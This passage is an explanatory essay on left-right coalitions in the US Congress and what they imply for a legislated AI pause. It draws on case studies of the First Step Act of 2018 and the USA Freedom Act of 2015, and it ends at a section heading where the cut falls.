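# Left-right coalitions in Congress and the prospects of an AI pause

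## What a left-right coalition is, and how it differs from having a party

A left-right coalition in the United States Congress unites members of the Democratic Party's left wing and the Republican Party's right wing behind one measure. The two wings agree on little else, and they usually want the measure for different reasons. Since about 2010, such coalitions have fought for shorter prison sentences, limits on government surveillance and cuts to the Pentagon's budget, often against the wishes of leaders in both parties. Their supporters call them transpartisan coalitions.

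Since 2023 a loose movement of researchers, activists and politicians has called for a halt to training the most advanced AI systems, and it has supporters at both ends of American politics. Neither party has adopted this demand, so its chance of becoming law depends on how much a left-right coalition can do in Congress without a party's support. The best evidence on that comes from fights over other issues.

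### Two ways of crossing the aisle

Much of the thinking about transpartisan coalitions comes from a small circle around New America, a think tank in Washington. Heather Hurlburt, a former Clinton administration official, set out the idea in 2014 with the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a magazine for foundations and nonprofits. Hurlburt then directed four case studies, and *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?* (Hurlburt and Polimedio 2016) draws general lessons from them.

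They define the transpartisan coalition against the older bipartisan compromise, in which party leaders or centrists make a deal that requires concessions from each side. Experts typically present the proposal as above ideology, and moderates in both parties promote it. A transpartisan coalition starts at the ideological edges, where an idea first wins approval from people whom one side already trusts as true conservatives or true progressives. It then gains allies on the opposite side who support the same policy because of a different worldview, so no member has to defend concessions to voters at home. Established centrists are often the last to support it.

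Prison reform is the standard example. New America's *How Conservatives and Progressives Will Work Together Next Year* (2016) describes an alliance in which progressives saw mass incarceration as a product of structural racism, while conservatives saw it as an overgrown government program and believed that offenders could find spiritual redemption. Both wanted fewer people in prison, and neither tried to discredit the other's reasons.

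Endorsements matter a great deal in this model. Liberals take an education plan to be liberal when a labor union backs it, and a Fox News host's support can likewise persuade a conservative audience that a plan is conservative. On prisons, Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, and Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, vouched for the proposals of Right on Crime, an initiative of a conservative think tank in Texas. Conservatives in the alliance behind the proposals avoided public coordination with reformers on the left, according to the 2014 article, and the Pew Charitable Trusts, a mainstream foundation that paid for much of Right on Crime's work, kept a low profile.

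The distinction is clearer at the start of a campaign than at the end. The two wings together fall well short of a majority in either chamber, so a transpartisan bill must also win over the middle to become law. It still differs from other bills in where the idea came from and who vouched for it.

### Why the center closed

The 2014 article traces the change to shifts within the parties. From the 1960s through the 1990s, Congress had many conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans. Party leaders were weak, and members built temporary majorities in almost any combination, which is how tax reform passed in the 1980s. The civil rights laws of the 1960s weakened white Southerners' support for the Democratic Party. Over the following decades, conservative Southern Democrats lost their seats or became Republicans, and each party grew more uniform.

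Members who agree with their leaders are willing to give them power. After Republicans took the House in 1994, Gingrich and his lieutenants weakened the committees and used their control of procedure to stop cross-party coalitions from forming. They also cut funding for research bodies that members had relied on to work with the other side. Among voters who identified with one party, the share who felt fairly warm toward the other also fell, from nearly half in the late 1970s to fewer than one in five by 2014.

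Hurlburt and Polimedio add that the division had spread to more and more issues. In 2008, both presidential candidates and the sitting president wanted to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay, but by 2016 Congress had split over it along party lines. Nine Republicans signed on to a health care bill in 2007 that largely resembled the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, yet the law passed in 2010 with only Democratic votes.

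The New America writers inferred from this that a different route had opened. If the people who decide what counts as conservative or progressive are at the ideological extremes, their approval gives a nervous member political cover that a centrist commission cannot.

The inference has a gap because ideological cover eases a member's fear of primary voters and donors but doesn't stop a Speaker from declining to schedule the bill. The same history explains how Speakers gained that power. The authors were aware of this problem. In 2014 they called openings for cross-party work "rare and getting rarer" and advised foundations to put most of their advocacy money behind allies on one side. *A New Politics Beyond 2020* (Schmitt, Drutman and colleagues, 2019) described a Senate so firmly controlled by the majority leader that senators had to beg for votes even on widely popular ideas.

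Hurlburt and Polimedio were more optimistic in 2016, when Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders were upsetting the two party establishments. They expected factional splits to make left-right organizing more productive. In a Gant News op-ed that year, *What's wrong with American politics?*, Hurlburt predicted that legislation would fare better in 2017, but conceded that transpartisan methods "don't replace money, votes or the balance of power."

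In April 2017 Hurlburt returned to the forecast in an essay for Vox, the opening of which New America (2017) carried. She now wrote in the past tense that organizers and think-tank analysts had predicted weakened party establishments would cede the initiative to outsider coalitions on a growing range of issues. New America had also expected divided government, but the election gave Republicans the presidency and both chambers. The result put even the prison reform alliance, the best-funded coalition of its kind, in doubt. The Marshall Project's *Can This Marriage Be Saved?* (2017) reported that Democrats had dug in as the party of resistance, while Republicans weighed their loyalty to the new president and to his attorney general, Jeff Sessions, who had fought the reform bill as a senator. Some conservative reformers wanted to give up on Washington and work in the states, but Congress passed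 the First Step Act, a federal prison and sentencing law, at the end of 2018.

### Better at stopping than at building

Hurlburt and Polimedio wrote in their 2016 study that the coalitions they examined "had more power to disrupt than to construct alternative policies."

One example is the campaign against Pentagon spending, which began in 2011, after the Tea Party, a movement of anti-spending conservatives, had sent to Congress a bloc of Republicans who did not defer to the party's defense hawks. Progressives and libertarians held a private retreat and agreed to press only for a lower total, leaving open which programs to cut and what to do with the savings. Defense spending fell for four years, with the largest single-year drop since the end of the Korean War. Then the Islamic State rose, Russia moved into Ukraine, and security became an election issue. Hawks in both parties restored much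 of the money through an account outside the regular budget.

It is hard to say how much credit the campaign deserves. Its members claim to have rallied the votes that kept the cuts in place. But the cuts, known as the sequester, were already required by a 2011 budget law, whose drafters meant them as a threat to force a deficit deal that was never reached. The coalition only had to stop Congress from canceling them.

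The fight over the Common Core, shared school standards that governors and experts had developed with bipartisan support, followed a similar course. Conservative media figures attacked the standards, left-wing activists joined in for their own reasons, and seven state legislatures suspended or overturned them. Congress barred the federal government from using its money to encourage their adoption. But the opponents had never agreed on a replacement. In 2016, 42 states and the District of Columbia were still using the standards, and some of the states that had dropped them had adopted near copies under another name.

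An attempt to build a new coalition fared worst. Between 2005 and 2009, environmental funders backed a group of evangelicals in the hope of winning conservative votes for a climate bill. They had misjudged the Republican coalition, in which fossil fuel producers had more influence than sympathetic pastors. Leading conservatives got the evangelical leadership to silence the movement's environmentalists.

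Prison reform is the exception, and the Pew Charitable Trusts credits that effort with sentencing changes in 31 states. Hurlburt and Polimedio attribute its success to unusually favorable conditions. Crime was falling, so neither party needed the issue to hold its supporters together. The prison industry was a weak opponent. Liberals and libertarians shared a distrust of state power, and large foundations paid for years of work that began in Texas, well away from Congress.

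A plausible reason for the lopsided record is that blocking a measure takes less agreement than enacting one. Members of a blocking coalition need to agree only that the measure is bad, while members of an enacting coalition must agree on a new law's text, its cost and who will run it to get it through every stage. The Fulcrum's *Can Coalitions Built on Opposition Govern?* similarly argues that parties need less internal agreement to resist a common opponent than to govern, because governing requires factions to trade off differing interests.

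Four cases are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and Hurlburt and Polimedio did not compare them with a matched set of centrist campaigns. Blocking legislation is easier than enacting it even for large parties, so some of what they observed may be true of Congress in general. The claim needs testing against cases where a left-right coalition tried to pass legislation.

### What a party supplies

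A cause has a party home when one of the two parties treats it as its own and gives it agenda time, money and votes. Agenda time may be the scarcest of these. Congress considers thousands of bills each two-year term but has floor time for only a small fraction, and the majority's leaders decide which bills get it.

Each party has whips, who count supporters before a vote and press doubtful members. The whips have leverage because party leaders influence committee seats and campaign funds. Members of a left-right coalition can only persuade each other, and they go back to being opponents on the next bill.

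The Affordable Care Act shows the value of having a party behind a law. Foundations had long pursued a bipartisan health bill, but some, chiefly Atlantic Philanthropies, also funded Health Care for America Now, a campaign that mobilized the left on the assumption that the law would need a committed constituency more than elite consensus. When Republican support vanished, Democratic leaders could still whip their majority and draw on that movement. After passage, Democrats defended the law in court and encouraged people to enroll, which nobody would be there to do if the coalition behind a law dissolved once it was signed.

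Even a party committed to a cause can fail to write it into law. Republicans campaigned for seven years on repealing the Affordable Care Act, won the House, the Senate and the presidency, and still could not enact a replacement in 2017. When a party adopts a cause, it can bring a bill to the floor with most of the necessary votes, but it still has to win the hardest ones.

### One bill's path through Congress

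Suppose a member of the House introduces a bill to halt the training of the largest AI models. The Speaker refers it to one or more committees. Each committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills get neither.

If the committee approves the bill, the majority's leaders decide whether it reaches the floor. The Rules Committee, which the Speaker's party dominates, sets how long members may debate the bill and which amendments they may offer. The bill then passes with a simple majority, which is 218 if all 435 members vote. A faster procedure skips the Rules Committee but requires a two-thirds vote, and it also needs the Speaker's approval.

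The Senate has its own committees, and the majority leader controls its schedule. A minority of senators can also stop the bill by refusing to end debate. Cloture, the vote that ends debate and allows a final vote, normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. No party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so almost any contested law needs senators from both parties. A procedure called reconciliation exempts certain budget bills from this requirement, but its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental, so a ban on training AI models would probably not qualify.

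Both chambers must pass identical text. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. A bill that has not completed this process when the two-year Congress ends has to start over.

A coalition without the support of party leaders has a few ways around them. The best known is the discharge petition. If 218 members sign it, the House must vote on a bill its leaders have refused to bring up. Signatures are public, so members of the majority who sign are openly defying their own leaders. The petition works only in the House, and a bill that passes this way still faces the Senate majority leader, the 60-vote threshold and the president. Sponsors can also try to attach their measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense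 authorization, though party leaders have a large say over what stays in the final version.

Timing can also help. If Congress does nothing, existing law usually stays in place, which favors whoever likes that law. A sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless Congress renews it, reverses this advantage. Defenders of the power must then assemble the majorities, and critics can ask for changes in exchange for their votes. Opponents of mass surveillance benefited from such a date in 2015, when Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. The sequester gave the Pentagon campaigners a similar advantage, because cuts would follow if Congress did nothing.

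### What counts as a major law

Campaigners call almost any signed bill historic, so it helps to judge every law by the same three criteria: how much of the problem it covers, what organized interests or the government lose under it, and whether it lasts.

A law's scope can limit its importance, however well it is drafted. When The Marshall Project wrote about the reform alliance in 2017, federal prisons held about 9 percent of the 2.2 million people behind bars in the United States, or roughly 200,000 people. A federal law that changed every one of their sentences would have left more than nine in ten prisoners unaffected.

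A law's cost is a rough measure of how much resistance a coalition overcame to pass it. A coalition shows more strength by passing a law that takes revenue from an industry with lobbyists, or requires the government to spend heavily, than by passing one that orders a study. By this measure, the climate bill that the evangelicals were supposed to rescue would have been a very large win, which helps explain why its opponents fought so hard.

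A law has to last to change policy rather than just interrupt it. The sequester applied to the whole defense budget and cost contractors real money, but within a few years Congress had found a way around it. It was an impressive tactical victory but not a major reform. A major law reaches widely, imposes real costs on those it affects, and lasts. A law that fails badly on any of these counts is modest, however long the fight for it took.

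### What an AI pause would ask of Congress

"Pause" covers at least three different demands, and they would meet different resistance.

An AI pause could be a temporary halt. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. A law imposing such a halt needs a threshold that separates forbidden training runs from permitted ones, and an agency able to inspect computing facilities. The end date makes the halt easier to accept, but also makes it a smaller measure when judged by how long it lasts.

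A conditional ban on superintelligence is a stronger demand. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human performance across most fields, though bills define it differently. The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The ban would have no end date and would stay until these conditions were met, so companies would bear the burden of proof. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is part of the campaign for such a ban.

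A halt to data center construction attracts people who care about electricity prices, water or farmland and have no opinion about superintelligence. This makes the alliance broader but less closely tied to that original concern. Companies could still train models in their existing data centers or build new ones abroad.

To become federal law, each of these demands needs a coalition that can pass a bill, because training and construction can continue if Congress does nothing. A data center can also be stopped locally, since its developer usually needs permits from local authorities and a county board can block the project by refusing one. Training a model doesn't require a county board's permission.

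## The First Step Act of 2018

The First Step Act is the best-known law that a left-right coalition has gotten through Congress. It shortened some federal sentences and gave many prisoners a way to be released early. When President Trump signed it on December 21, 2018, the coalition had been working for more than a decade, mostly in state capitals, and had already failed once to get a stronger bill through Congress.

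### How conservatives came to back reform

Through the 1980s and 1990s, Republicans won elections by promising longer sentences, and many Democrats matched them. Dagan and Teles (2016), in *Prison Break*, describe how conservatives in Washington and in Republican states such as Texas and Georgia later dropped that message and began to lead the effort to slow prison growth. Dagan and Teles dispute the usual explanation that the main cause was the expense of prisons. The timing supports their view, since earlier recessions had strained state budgets without turning conservatives against prisons.

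In their account, who made the case mattered more. Charles Colson, an aide to Richard Nixon who went to prison over Watergate, founded Prison Fellowship, an evangelical ministry to prisoners. Pat Nolan, who later worked with him, had led the Republicans in California's state assembly before serving a federal sentence for corruption. Both men had conservative credentials and knew prisons firsthand. They described prisons as a costly government program with poor results, which is how conservatives already talked about welfare. Republican legislators found it hard to dismiss this argument as liberal softness when it came from Colson or Nolan, and later endorsements from Gingrich and Meese helped protect many more politicians from the same charge. Reformers on the left continued to make their own case about race and justice.

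In 2007 the Texas legislature's budget office projected that the state would need about 17,000 more prison beds within five years. Jerry Madden, the Republican who chaired the House corrections committee, and John Whitmire, his Democratic counterpart in the Senate, persuaded their colleagues to put about $241 million into drug treatment, probation and halfway houses instead. The prison population did not grow as projected, and Texas later closed prisons. Crime was falling almost everywhere in those years, so the episode does not show that treatment programs made Texas safer. But crime had not risen, and Republican governors elsewhere could now cite the example of a state known for being tough on crime. Georgia's Nathan Deal was among those who followed it.

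### From the 2015 bill to the 2018 law

The coalition's first big federal bill was the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act of 2015. Its lead sponsor was Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who had defended mandatory minimum sentences for years. Dick Durbin of Illinois led for the Democrats. The bill would have cut the mandatory life sentence for a third major drug offense to 25 years and the 20-year minimum for a second offense to 15 years. Many people already serving the old sentences could have asked a judge for the new ones.

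The committee approved the bill by 15 votes to 5 in October 2015, and Barack Obama was ready to sign it. Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, never brought it to the floor. His party was divided, with Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Jeff Sessions of Alabama leading the opposition, and an election was coming. In the House, conservatives also wanted to make prosecutors prove criminal intent for more federal crimes, as did the Koch network. Obama's Justice Department and many Democrats opposed this because they thought it would protect corporate defendants. Both wings could support shorter drug sentences, but the right's distrust of federal prosecutors also led it to demand a change that much of the left would not accept.

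Trump's election seemed to end the bill's chances, since Sessions became attorney general. It survived in the White House because of Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser, whose father had served time in federal prison. Kushner began with programs and early release for people already in prison, which Sessions found easier to tolerate. Doug Collins, a Georgia Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, a New York Democrat, sponsored a House bill along these lines that left sentencing law almost unchanged. The House passed it in May 2018 by 360 votes to 59.

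That omission split the left. Van Jones, a former Obama adviser who had co-founded the reform group #cut50, worked with Kushner and backed the House bill. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other civil rights groups opposed it because it did nothing about the length of sentences. Grassley and Durbin refused to move a bill without sentencing changes.

The Senate bill of November 2018 combined the House's prison provisions with a reduced version of the 2015 sentencing package. The new drug minimums were still 25 and 15 years, but they applied only to people not yet sentenced. Retroactive relief survived only for people with old crack cocaine sentences. The coalition had started at the edges of the two parties, but it ended in something close to an ordinary bipartisan compromise. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The First Step Act of 2018 (S.3649)* (2018) lists twelve sponsors, six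 from each party. Some, such as Mike Lee on the right and Cory Booker on the left, fit the picture of a transpartisan coalition, but others, such as Grassley, Durbin and Chris Coons, were senior or centrist figures.

Conservative supporters of the bill tried to persuade the remaining Republicans. Mark Holden, general counsel of Koch Industries, lobbied for it, and the Koch network's advocacy groups promoted it to conservative voters. The Fraternal Order of Police, the largest police organization in the country, endorsed it. Sessions left office on November 7, and a week later Trump announced his support for the bill.

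McConnell still hesitated, saying that the Senate had little time left before the end of the year. Trump pressed him in public. The sponsors made more kinds of prisoner ineligible for early release, which won the support of Ted Cruz of Texas. Democrats had just won the House, so Republicans knew that any bill in 2019 would start from a more liberal text. On December 11 McConnell said he would allow a vote, "at the request of the president." The ACLU now urged senators to vote yes. Cotton and John Kennedy of Louisiana offered three amendments to tighten the bill, all of which failed. The Senate passed it by 87 votes to 12 on December 18, and the House by 358 to 36 two days later. All the votes against it came from Republicans.

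The First Step Act received 27 more votes than cloture requires. The 2015 bill would surely have done worse, because some of those votes depended on the cuts and others on Trump's endorsement. Nobody knows whether it had 60 votes, because McConnell never brought it to the floor. The coalition was much the same in both years, but for a few weeks at the end of 2018 it also had something like a party's backing. A Republican president wanted a signing ceremony, which gave McConnell a reason to give floor time to a bill that divided Republican senators.

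### What the law does

The law's most complicated part is its system of earned time credits. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if successive assessments rate them as unlikely to reoffend. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the first 365 days of credit let prisoners start supervised release earlier, when a probation officer monitors them after prison. Further credits move them to a halfway house or home confinement. Prisoners whom the Bureau of Prisons rates as medium or high risk need a warden's approval to use their credits. The law excludes people convicted of any of dozens of offenses, which the National Institute of Corrections groups into categories such as violence, terrorism, sex crimes and high-level drug offenses.

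The law also retroactively increased the ordinary reduction for good behavior. Prisoners can now get up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence, compared with about 47 under the Bureau's old counting method.

The law lowered two mandatory minimum drug sentences and narrowed the list of earlier crimes that trigger them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Correctional Reform and the First Step Act of 2018* (2018), an earlier drug felony used to count if it carried more than a year in prison. Now it must carry at least ten years, though some violent felonies also count. The law also gave judges more room to go below a minimum for people with short criminal records, and it ended one way prosecutors could stack long gun sentences on someone with no earlier conviction.

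Until 2010, 5 grams of crack carried the same five-year minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder cocaine, and most people sentenced for crack were Black. Congress raised the crack threshold to 28 grams that year but did not change existing sentences. The First Step Act's crack provision let people with the old sentences ask a court to apply the 2010 rules.

Compassionate release lets a judge shorten a sentence for "extraordinary and compelling" reasons, such as terminal illness. Before 2018, only the Bureau of Prisons could ask a court for it. The First Step Act lets prisoners ask for it themselves if the Bureau refuses or doesn't answer within 30 days. The change mattered because the Bureau rarely asks. Its director approved only 172 requests between the law's passage and January 2024, according to figures in the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2024).

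### One prisoner's sentence

Patrick Smith grew up in Alabama and became addicted to drugs as a teenager. KSAT's *A freed man faces life back in prison* (2026) reports that he already had convictions for selling crack at 17 and for marijuana when a federal court convicted him for his part in a drug ring he joined in 2010. Because of those earlier convictions, the law required a life sentence. The judge doubted that the sentence fit the crime but had no choice. Smith received the longest sentence of the 20 people in the case.

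Prosecutors say that the same conviction and record would carry a minimum of 25 years today. Suppose a court now sentences a man like Smith to exactly that. He behaves well, stays eligible, and the Bureau rates him a low risk, so he earns credits at the higher rate of 15 days for every 30. (In practice he would start at the lower rate for some months.)

Twenty-five years is 9,131 days. Good conduct takes off 54 days for each year, or 1,350 in all, and leaves 7,781. He earns half a day of credit for each day in prison and can leave once his credits equal the time he still has to serve. That happens after 5,187 days, when he has 2,594 days of credit. The first 365 start his supervised release earlier, and he spends the other 2,229 in a halfway house or at home.

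| Part of the sentence | Days | Years |
|---|---|---|
| In prison | 5,187 | 14.2 |
| Halfway house or home confinement | 2,229 | 6.1 |
| Cut by starting supervised release early | 365 | 1.0 |
| Cut for good conduct | 1,350 | 3.7 |
| Full sentence | 9,131 | 25.0 |

The law has reduced this man's life sentence to about 14 years in prison. If he were rated medium-risk, he would need a warden's approval to use his credits. Without it, he would serve about 21 years, less any halfway-house time the Bureau allowed him under an older law. According to GAO, the Bureau approved 36 of the 304 petitions it received from February 2023 to February 2025.

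The real Smith got none of this. The new minimum did not apply to him because he was sentenced before the law passed, and credits cannot shorten a life sentence because they can never equal the time remaining. In 2023 the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, said judges could sometimes consider a change in the law when deciding whether to grant compassionate release to a prisoner who had served at least ten years of an unusually long sentence. A judge granted Smith compassionate release in 2024, after 13 years.

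In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the gap between old and new penalties is not a valid reason for compassionate release. Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed to "Congress's deliberate decision not to extend newly reduced penalties to those already sentenced." That decision was one of the concessions made to get the bill through the Senate. Since the ruling, prosecutors have challenged Smith's release. FAMM, a sentencing reform group, estimates that about a dozen people could go back to prison.

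### Releases and reoffending

By late January 2024, 44,673 people had left federal custody under the law's various provisions, according to the Justice Department. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Use of First Step Act* (2026), which counted only releases through time credits, found that 41,548 people left custody early during fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Many people appear in both counts, so the two can't be added together.

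By early 2024, 9.7 percent of the 44,673 people had been arrested again or returned to federal prison. For federal prisoners in general, the figure is about 45 percent. Advocates often compare the two rates, as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, did using a general rate of 46.2 percent. The comparison makes the law look far more effective than the evidence supports.

One problem with comparing the two rates is that they cover different periods. The general rate covers three years after release, while the First Step figure includes both people who had been out for several years and people who had left prison a few weeks earlier and had little time to be arrested. The Justice Department warns that the rates are not comparable and expects its First Step figure to rise.

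The other problem is that the people released under the act were not typical of federal prisoners. Congress designed the credits to favor low-risk prisoners and excluded many violent offenders. According to the department's tables, high-security prisons held about 15 percent of the people in federal prisons in early 2024 but accounted for fewer than 2 percent of First Step releases. Of the people released from those prisons under the act, 44.8 percent reoffended, roughly the general rate.

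In *First Step Act*, an analysis for the think tank Council on Criminal Justice, Bhati (2024) tried to make a fairer comparison by estimating how often people released before the law would have reoffended if they had had the same mix of risk ratings and the same time outside as the First Step group. His estimate was 21.5 percent, so the First Step group still reoffended less than half as often. Bhati does not claim that the law caused the whole difference. The pandemic disrupted police and courts during part of the period, and people who qualified for early release may have differed from others with the same risk rating. He worked from published totals because he lacked data on individuals.

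The department's tables also show little sign that prison programs account for the low rate. People who completed no program reoffended at a rate of 9.6 percent, and people who completed one at 9.4 percent. This comparison is crude because many in the first group were low-risk people with sentences too short for any program. A reasonable reading is that the government released tens of thousands of mostly low-risk people early and that relatively few have reoffended since. We still don't know how much the law changed anyone's behavior.

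The Bureau of Prisons has also been slow to give prisoners what the law promises. GAO looked at 29,934 people who could have moved to a halfway house or home confinement between March 31 and December 31, 2024, and found that 71 percent did not get all the credits they had earned. Prison staff blamed a shortage of halfway house beds. But the Bureau applied the credits toward supervised release in 98 percent of cases.

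People on both the left and the right have complained about this. Peter Navarro, a Trump ally who went to federal prison in 2024 for contempt of Congress, argued in *From Prison Cell to Federal Reform* (2026) that miscalculated credits had kept tens of thousands of people in prison for months too long. Senator Booker promised to demand answers from the Bureau of Prisons over the same delays, according to NOTUS's *Bureau of Prisons Wastes Millions Holding Inmates It Could Transfer*. The law still has defenders on both sides, though neither party has made administering it a priority.

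### Objections from both sides

Cotton was the bill's most persistent opponent. He had said in 2016 that the United States had an "under-incarceration problem," and he attacked the First Step Act as a jailbreak. He mainly argued that the list of excluded crimes had gaps, so people convicted of serious violent offenses would get out early and some would harm new victims. Lee, a former federal prosecutor, was among the conservatives who responded. Supporters pointed out that prisoners needed a low risk rating or a warden's approval before they could use credits, and that nearly all of them would eventually be released anyway.

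The later record doesn't fully settle this. About 4,300 of the people released under the law had reoffended by early 2024, and nearly a third of the cases through 2022 involved broken supervision rules with no new crime, as Bhati notes. But Cotton's argument is about the extra months of freedom, when even a low-risk person can commit robberies they couldn't commit from prison. The published rates do not separate arrests in those months from later ones, so they cannot show how many crimes a longer stay would have prevented.

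Critics who doubted that prisoners would really earn their credits have better evidence. The inspector general found that 24 percent of the people released early on credits in fiscal 2022 to 2024 had not completed a single program. The statute ties credits to successful participation in programs, but the Bureau awards them to prisoners in good standing, a status they can keep without attending any. One defense of this practice is that prisons often lack the teachers or rooms to run the programs, and prisoners would otherwise lose credits through no fault of their own. But it weakens the incentive to participate that supporters had promised.

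Reformers on the left thought the bill was too weak. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers welcomed its passage in *Congress Passes First Step Act* (2018) but said it had wanted much more sweeping changes. Others objected to the long list of exclusions and to the risk rating, which relies partly on criminal history and so can reflect racial differences in policing. The Justice Department acknowledges racial disparities in its rating tool and says it is trying to reduce them. Some activists also feared that politicians would pursue no further reform.

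Supporters replied that prisoners should not have to wait for a better Congress. They had a strong case, because the 2015 bill had never passed and so had helped nobody. But the left's holdouts could point out that the 2018 law would have contained almost no sentencing reform if Grassley, Durbin and the civil rights groups had accepted the House bill in May. Their refusal improved the law, and they could refuse without killing the bill because Kushner and Trump wanted one to sign.

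### How large a law it was

The law applies only to the federal system, which holds a small share of the country's prisoners. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2024* reports 158,637 federal prisoners at the end of 2022. State prisons held about 1.02 million people that year, judging from figures quoted in BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026). That puts the federal share at about 13 percent. The 9 percent figure from 2017 is lower because it also counts people in local jails. About 63 percent of state prisoners were serving time for violent offenses, a group that even most state reforms have avoided.

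The law's reach within the federal system is considerable. The number of federal prisoners fell by about a sixth, from 185,617 in fiscal 2017 to 154,093 at the end of 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026). The law didn't cause all of that decline, since the population had been shrinking for four years before Congress acted and the pandemic sped up releases.

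The law did little harm to anyone able to fight back. No industry lost a major source of income, and prosecutors kept most of their bargaining power because the mandatory minimums were shortened rather than abolished. But Congress has appropriated $2.53 billion to carry out the law, according to the inspector general. The savings conservatives had hoped for had not appeared by 2024, because the Bureau of Prisons still pays for people in halfway houses and home confinement.

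The First Step Act has lasted better than the defense cuts of the same decade. Ron DeSantis promised to repeal it when he ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2023, but he lost to Donald Trump, who had signed it. A White House official told reporters in 2026 that Trump was still proud of the law. Some of its provisions have expired, however. A pilot program that moved about 1,250 elderly and terminally ill prisoners into home confinement ended in 2023, and the requirement that the Justice Department report on the law each year lapsed in 2025. Judged by its reach, cost and durability, the act is a real reform of federal prisons but only a modest response to mass incarceration.

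Congress has not passed a larger second law. It created a new system of prison inspections in 2024, but bills to shorten more sentences have stalled. In 2021, Durbin and Grassley introduced a bill to make the new drug minimums retroactive, which would have helped people in Smith's position, but it never reached the Senate floor. The EQUAL Act, which would have ended the remaining gap between crack and powder cocaine sentences, came closer, passing the House 361 to 66 in September 2021. Eleven Republican senators then sponsored it, enough to end debate if every Democrat joined them. Democrats controlled the Senate schedule, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, was a sponsor, but he never called a vote. Murders had risen sharply since 2020, and a floor debate would have let Republicans force votes on crime just before the 2022 elections.

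## The USA Freedom Act of 2015

The USA Freedom Act ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Civil libertarians on the left and libertarian Republicans began fighting the program in 2013, against the leaders of both parties, and Barack Obama signed the law on June 2, 2015. The surveillance power they opposed was due to expire, so a majority leader who wanted to keep it had to bring the subject to the floor. The sponsors of the stalled sentencing bills lacked that advantage.

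### How the government collected phone records

Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism and espionage investigations through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers the government's surveillance requests in secret. From 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorized investigation, a standard that a suspect's hotel bills would easily meet.

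That same year the government persuaded the court to accept a far broader reading, arguing that terrorists' calls were somewhere in the country's phone records, so all of the records were relevant. The court then ordered large phone companies to send their customers' records every day to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Each record showed which number had called which, when, and for how long, but included no names or conversation. The NSA kept the records for five years.

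Analysts could search the database only by starting from a phone number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. But they could then look at every number it had been in contact with, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 new contacts, the first step would produce 100 numbers, the second 10,000 and the third a million. In 2012 the NSA started from fewer than 300 numbers, which was still enough to expose the calls of a great many people who were not suspected of anything.

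The public learned of the program in June 2013, when the Guardian published a court order to a Verizon subsidiary. The newspaper's source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Three months earlier, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

Snowden's documents also described surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a separate power that Congress created in 2008. Under Section 702, the government obtains from American companies the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. This includes what Americans write or say to those foreigners.

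### The Amash-Conyers amendment

Two Michigan congressmen, the libertarian Republican Justin Amash and the liberal Democrat John Conyers, tried to end the phone records program through the annual defense spending bill. Their amendment, debated on July 24, 2013, would have barred the use of the bill's money to carry out any Section 215 order that was not limited to records about a person under investigation (Congressional Record, 2013).

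Amash told the House that he was defending the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican and the Patriot Act's principal author, said it was time to stop collecting data on people who were not under investigation. Another supporter warned that call records would reveal how often someone phoned "the local Tea Party or ACLU affiliate."

The amendment failed by 205 votes to 217, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group that tracked the bill. Ninety-four Republicans and 111 Democrats voted for it. Seven changed votes would have reversed the result, even though the White House had lobbied against the amendment and John Boehner, the Republican Speaker, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader, voted no.

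Members who wanted to show concern for privacy could cast an easier vote that day, for an amendment by Mike Pompeo of Kansas. It forbade the NSA to target Americans or store the content of their communications, and it passed 409 to 12. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, called the amendment a "fig leaf" because it restated existing law and did nothing about the phone records.

Hurlburt and Polimedio count surveillance among the issues where liberal and libertarian ideas overlap. Some activists who had met through the campaign against Pentagon spending later worked together on surveillance. The Bill of Rights Defense Committee, a civil liberties group, brought together city councils from progressive college towns and rural conservative strongholds. The left and right made much the same constitutional argument but distrusted the government for different reasons. The left remembered the FBI's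 spying on civil rights and antiwar groups, while many conservatives were angry in 2013 that the Internal Revenue Service had singled out Tea Party groups for scrutiny.

### Two votes short in 2014

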